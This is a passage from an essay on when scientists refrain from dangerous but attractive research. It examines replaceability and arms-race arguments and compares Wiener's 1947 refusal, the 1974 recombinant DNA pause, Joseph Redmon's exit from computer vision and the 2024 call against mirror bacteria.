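If there is only a one in three chance that her replacement will be that careless, and otherwise he will be as careful as she is, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can estimate such small differences reliably, so a real researcher can't use this calculation to decide what to do. But it shows that "someone else will do it" is an incomplete argument, because she also needs to know how soon the other person will do it, how carefully, and what she would do instead.

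There is some reason to expect that someone who refuses dangerous work will be replaced by someone less careful. People who refuse such work are more worried than average, so whoever takes the job is likely to be less worried. This is the best argument for staying at a company one considers reckless, and Jacob Coxon reported that his colleagues at Anthropic apply similar reasoning to the company as a whole. But worried people aren't always careful, and a junior researcher may have no say over the decisions that matter. Someone who stays for this reason should be able to point to something she has made safer.

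The argument also fails if too many people use it. Suppose 100 careful researchers each join a project to keep out someone worse, but only 20 careless ones are qualified and willing. If all the careful ones refused, the project would be 80 people short. Each of them may be right that a single refusal would change little, but together they supply most of the workforce. Each person becomes harder to replace as others refuse, so it matters whether resignations spread.

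The technology's benefits complicate the calculation further. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 1.2 million a week. If the finished technology would prevent about 7 per cent of those deaths, a week's delay would lead to about 80,000 more deaths and cancel the gain in the original example. Someone who expects great medical benefits and little danger can therefore reasonably refuse to slow down. Counting people not yet born would probably favour delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a week's wait for a medicine would not.

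Replaceability is thus a sound argument in some circumstances, but it is easy to abuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes the worry that people would rationalize "all sorts of terrible behavior" by claiming that it made no difference. A researcher estimating how quickly her employer could replace her benefits from the job, so she would do well to ask someone else for the estimate.

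### Three forms of the technological imperative

During the debate over the hydrogen bomb, its supporters often said that it had to be built. Galison and Bernstein point out that this claim can be a prediction or an instruction, and they distinguish abstract, political and competitive forms of this technological imperative. Some of these forms are easier to disprove with evidence than others.

| Form | What supporters of the bomb argued | What would count against it |
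|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Science follows every line of inquiry, and trying to stop it is both futile and wrong | A feasible technology that nobody has built by a stated date |
| Political | Scientists owe their country whatever weapons they can develop, and revealing a terrible weapon is the best way to prevent its use | Someone using a weapon after its power is known |
| Competitive | If the bomb is feasible, one of the two rivals will build it, so America must be first | Evidence that the rival is not building it, or would stop if America did |

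The abstract form underlies Teller's duty to explore. He often argued that technical progress was "out of our hands". If he meant that somebody will eventually build every possible weapon, no evidence could refute him, because any weapon not yet built might still be built later. For the same reason, the prediction is little use to someone deciding what to do this year. Adding a date would make it testable but much less certain. The claim that holding back is wrong is moral, and Kitcher's arguments bear on it more than any evidence could.

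One political argument for going ahead is that scientists only do the research, and politicians decide how to use it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, compared physicists who explore horrible weapons to a cancer specialist who displays the pathology of the disease without wanting it to spread. The comparison fails because cancer exists whether or not anyone studies it, while the hydrogen bomb did not exist until physicists made one.

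Supporters also made a factual claim, that demonstrating the bomb would ensure that nobody ever used it. The record is mixed. On 6 August 1945 the world learned what an atomic bomb could do, and three days later the United States dropped another. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Fear of such weapons may explain that, but so may luck, and we can't test which. Even if we knew, we would still have to decide whether scientists owe their governments every weapon they can devise.

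Evidence bears most directly on the competitive argument, which applies the replaceability argument to countries. Whether a rival is building a weapon, and how far it has got, are questions of fact. Late in 1944, American intelligence found that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb, which removed the reason many physicists had joined the American project. In 1949, Fermi wanted to head off the hydrogen bomb but reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop it if the Soviet Union did.

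Even when a rival is real, it doesn't follow that a country should try to be first. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb noted that the cities most exposed to air attack were on the coasts, and that most Americans lived near a coast while hardly any Soviet citizens did. America might therefore be more vulnerable if both countries had the bomb. Supporters answered that it would be worse still if only the Soviet Union had one. Settling the disagreement required knowing whether the Soviet Union would hold back if America did, and nobody tried to find out by making an agreement that both sides could check.

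Suspicion can also start a race. If each side begins work because it suspects the other, each will soon find its suspicion confirmed, even though neither might have started alone. Intelligence about a rival's current work can't show whether the rival would have started without a competitor.

The competitive argument depends partly on how far ahead or behind rivals are, and AI researchers can check this more easily than physicists could in 1950 because they can test the models that rival companies release. They can't test models that a rival keeps to itself, and those may be much more powerful.

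## When have scientists held back from work that attracted them?

Any scientist who gave up work that attracted them is a counterexample to the claim that people always go ahead when they see something technically sweet. Joseph Rotblat and Jacob Coxon both left dangerous projects, but they said little in their accounts about how attractive they found the work. Four other cases are more useful: a mathematician in 1947, molecular biologists in 1974, a computer scientist in 2020 and a group of biologists in 2024.

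### Norbert Wiener's missile paper

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

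He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not always innocent. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect American ones. He also thought the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least.

Wiener's refusal can hardly have slowed the missile project. He pointed out that the government owned the paper and could supply it, and he called his protest "pro forma". He went further, saying he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Biographers report that he refused military money until his death in 1964.

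But Wiener gave up only one application of his ideas and the people who wanted it. He kept the theory, which was surely the part he found technically sweet. A year later he published his book *Cybernetics*. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he describes the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control, with photoelectric cells or thermometers as its sense organs. Engineers can use the same principle to steer a missile.

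A well-known professor could also disappoint an aircraft company without much risk. He seems to have suffered nothing worse for the letter than criticism, some of it fair. In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and said that people with lower moral standards and better logic had attacked it successfully.

### The pause in genetic engineering

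In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that they could join pieces of DNA from different sources and copy them inside bacteria. This method, known as recombinant DNA, could let biologists isolate and study almost any gene, and many were eager to use it.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already held back from one such experiment. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

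In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so biologists knew roughly how long they would have to wait.

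About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than biologists had feared.

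Biologists therefore paused certain experiments for about seven months, and some for longer, while continuing other research. Participants have since said that laboratories kept to the pause. This is good evidence that scientists can wait for an answer they badly want, even when a competitor could get ahead by cheating. But Berg and his colleagues never asked anyone to give up the method for good, so we can't tell whether biologists would have agreed to that.

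### Joseph Redmon leaves computer vision

Joseph Redmon was a graduate student at the University of Washington when he created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that quickly finds and labels the objects in an image. The 2018 paper on its third version ended with doubts, including a question quoted by Clark (2018) in *ImportAI 88*: "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" It also included a bitter joke that Google, Facebook and the military were behind much of the research. Redmon released the new version despite these doubts, following the order Oppenheimer had described, in which scientists build something first and debate what to do with it afterwards.

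On 20 February 2020, Joseph Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of the effect his work was having. He wrote that he had "loved the work", but the military uses and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reprints the message. Some other AI researchers thought he was exactly the sort of person who should continue.

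Of the four cases, Redmon's is the clearest example of someone giving up research he enjoyed, but his curiosity may have been fading. *You Only Look Once*, an encyclopedia article, says that the third version contained only "incremental" improvements, so the problem may have become routine. His own words count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

Three other developers released a fourth version of YOLO that April, and by 2025 there was a twelfth. Redmon could not have prevented this, because he had already published his code, at least some of it under a licence that let anyone reuse it.

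His break from research lasted several years but wasn't permanent. On his website, which features his talk *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026), he says he left AI research after the third version. He lists no papers between 2018 and one for a 2026 conference, though he submitted a doctoral thesis, *Practical Computer Vision*, in 2021. So he gave up years of publishing at a stage when most researchers are building a career.

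Redmon now works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, on a model that analyses satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, explains that the model's licence restricts military, defence-related and extractive uses. But the team also tested the model on finding ships and estimating their length and type, which would interest navies as well as fisheries patrols. Anyone can download the model, so the restrictions depend on users following the licence.

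### Biologists who wanted to make mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all these molecules. Nobody has made one, but some biologists wanted to, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might help to produce long-lasting medicines. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

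In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should make such an organism. They included recipients of the 2019 grant, and two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

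Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first. They still called their analysis uncertain, but thought the possible harm far outweighed the benefits, since chemists can make mirror medicines without mirror bacteria. McCarty and Moorhouse's own view is that "it is best not to find out".

The 38 scientists gave up a distant ambition, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. The scientists also recommended no new limits on most of the work they were already doing, such as making individual mirror proteins or building ordinary cells from scratch.

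Two years later their restraint seems to be holding. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions that summer, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

But Ireland reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and further progress could allow more people to try to make a whole organism. Ireland writes that those who might try include a bioterrorist, a rogue state and "even just a curious scientist". The real test of scientists' restraint will come when the organism is a year or two away instead of ten or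 more.

### Which conditions made restraint easier?

Six conditions might plausibly help scientists to hold back:

| Condition | Wiener, 1947 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Redmon, 2020 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work was at an early stage | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Few people could do it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody feared a rival | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Respected peers had shown the danger | No | Yes | No | Yes |
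| Other attractive problems were available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The decision came before success was near | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| *Did the work stop?* | No | For some months | No | So far |

Wiener and Redmon refused although almost every condition was against them, so an individual apparently does not need favourable conditions to hold back. But their refusals did not stop the work. In the other two cases, a whole field held back, and nearly all the favourable conditions were present.

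We can't tell from four cases which conditions matter most, because the favourable conditions occurred together. The only condition all four cases share is that the scientists had other problems to work on, and that probably explains little by itself. The physicists at Los Alamos could have gone back to cosmic rays in May 1945, but hardly any did.

The history of mirror life offers a better comparison, because scientists received the same warning twice. In 1992 two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, read about a newly made mirror enzyme and replied that mirror life, if it escaped, would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. They advised anyone thinking of making it to consider the matter in detail first. The work was at an even earlier stage than in 2024, few people could have done it, and there was no obvious rival. Yet McCarty and Moorhouse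 write that interest in creating mirror organisms grew over the following decades, and the National Science Foundation later paid for an attempt.

By 2024, a 300-page technical report supported the warnings about mirror life, and some of the people issuing them had led the effort to create it. This suggests that a convincing demonstration of the danger by respected colleagues matters a good deal, and that work being at an early stage is not enough to make scientists hold back. The comparison isn't perfect, because the technology had also advanced by then, which made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction.

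Fear of a rival could still undo the agreement on mirror life. If one government suspected another of making mirror bacteria, its own biologists would have a respectable reason to start making them too, as physicists did with the bomb in 1939. Adamala and colleagues seem to have foreseen something like this. They want any research on defences to be open and international, so that countries trust each other's intentions, and they say it should never produce mirror bacteria or their key components.

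### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before a project becomes exciting, scientists can decide what would make them stop. The mirror-life group did this for a whole field. They accept work on individual mirror molecules, but they don't want anyone to make a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. A laboratory would reach either limit well before it had a living organism.

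Such a limit is hard to set correctly. McCarty and Moorhouse suggest that a law might ban mirror-image DNA and RNA longer than, for example, 1,000 units. But they also report that a laboratory had already copied 2,900 units of mirror DNA into RNA in 2022, so the ban would have come too late to prevent work that scientists considered harmless. The limit could still be much higher, since one bacterial genome that researchers have synthesised is about 4 million units long.

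A stopping condition also needs a number, a date and someone to apply it. Lena, the invented researcher, set none of these, so she could dismiss the six repairs out of 40 as a small sample. She would have found this harder if she had written beforehand that she would not publish with fewer than 20 repairs in three months, and had given a colleague on another project the right to hold the paper back.

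None of the four cases shows that such conditions work under pressure. No laboratory is yet known to have reached the limits on mirror life, and the 1974 pause ended on schedule. Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos kept working past its own deadline.

### Asking someone outside the work

More evidence supports having other people judge the risk, though it is still limited. Berg put off his experiment after a biologist from another laboratory objected. The group that studied mirror bacteria included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists as well as people who had wanted to make the bacteria, and it reached a conclusion that most of its members had not expected. Philip Tetlock's experiments on accountability also support this approach.

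By contrast, the rule that prompted Redmon's announcement asked researchers to judge their own work. He was responding to a debate about new NeurIPS conference guidelines that told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Writing such a section may make authors think, but they still want to publish their papers.

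In his letter, Wiener refused to accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". Wartime secrecy had already kept scientists from talking to one another, and he feared that continuing it in peacetime would make them totally irresponsible. The people working on a project should therefore still think about its dangers, even if an outsider has the power to stop it. The choice of outsider also matters, because a general who wants the missile has as strong a motive to continue as any physicist.

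### Making the safer problem interesting

Scientists will probably find it easier to give up a fascinating problem if they have another one to work on. Redmon's new work shows that a safer problem can also be technically sweet. His satellite model learns by predicting hidden parts of images in a compressed form. His team started with an approach in which the part that compresses the images learns at the same time, but training collapsed. When they replaced that part with a fixed random one, the score on one test rose from 7.9 to 35.2. The improvement is surprising because a part that never learns would seem likely to make the results worse.

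The results are also useful. With one partner's data on mangrove forests, the team raised the accuracy score from 95.3 to 98.1 per cent and can now produce new maps every month instead of every year. In an interview for The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, Redmon talks about the model's design and performance with evident enthusiasm. But he doesn't discuss his decision to stop, so we can't tell whether he would have returned to riskier work if nobody had offered him this project.

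Mirror biology has safer problems too. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and finding ways to detect mirror bacteria. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detection may now be possible. A biologist fascinated by mirror molecules can work on these problems without making anything that reproduces.

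Scott Stern's study of biologists' job offers gives a funder some reason to expect that an interesting safe problem would attract good people even if a company offered more money to work on a dangerous one. However, a safer problem can lead back to the dangerous one. Better mirror enzymes help chemists design medicines, but they also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell, and a researcher who would like to see that cell has a motive to overlook this risk.

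### The refusals nobody hears about

We know about Wiener because he sent his letter to other people, and about Redmon because he joined an argument on Twitter. Redmon wrote that he had already stopped, and if he did so soon after the third version of YOLO, as his website suggests, he may have kept quiet about it for more than a year. Without that argument, he might have looked like any other graduate student who had stopped publishing.

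Most people who turn down work for moral reasons probably never announce it. Suppose 1,000 researchers are offered fascinating but dangerous work, and 100 refuse because of the danger. If 98 of them say they are too busy and two explain their real reason in a letter to a magazine, a historian will find only two moral refusals and may wrongly conclude that the work was almost irresistible.

People at the time also disagreed about how common such refusals were. The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served during the war. Three months later Fenwick, who like the editor gave no figures, wrote that the great body of scientists seemed content to enjoy public esteem and their unexpected pay rises.

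Famous refusals may also be unrepresentative. Wiener was an eminent professor and Redmon had created one of the best-known programs in his field, so both could expect an audience and probably another job. A junior researcher who refuses may suffer far more for it and influence nobody. Public refusal also brings moral credit, which gives people who were bored or leaving anyway a reason to say they acted on conscience.

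Failed attempts at restraint are forgotten too. Few people would remember the 1992 warning about mirror life if later scientists had not raised the same concern. In many other small fields with no rival and plenty of other problems to work on, somebody may have urged caution and been ignored. If so, the conditions in the table are less helpful than they look.

Laboratories and funders could more easily find out when scientists hold back by asking everyone who turns down a job or withdraws from a project why. They could keep the names confidential and publish how many people gave each reason.
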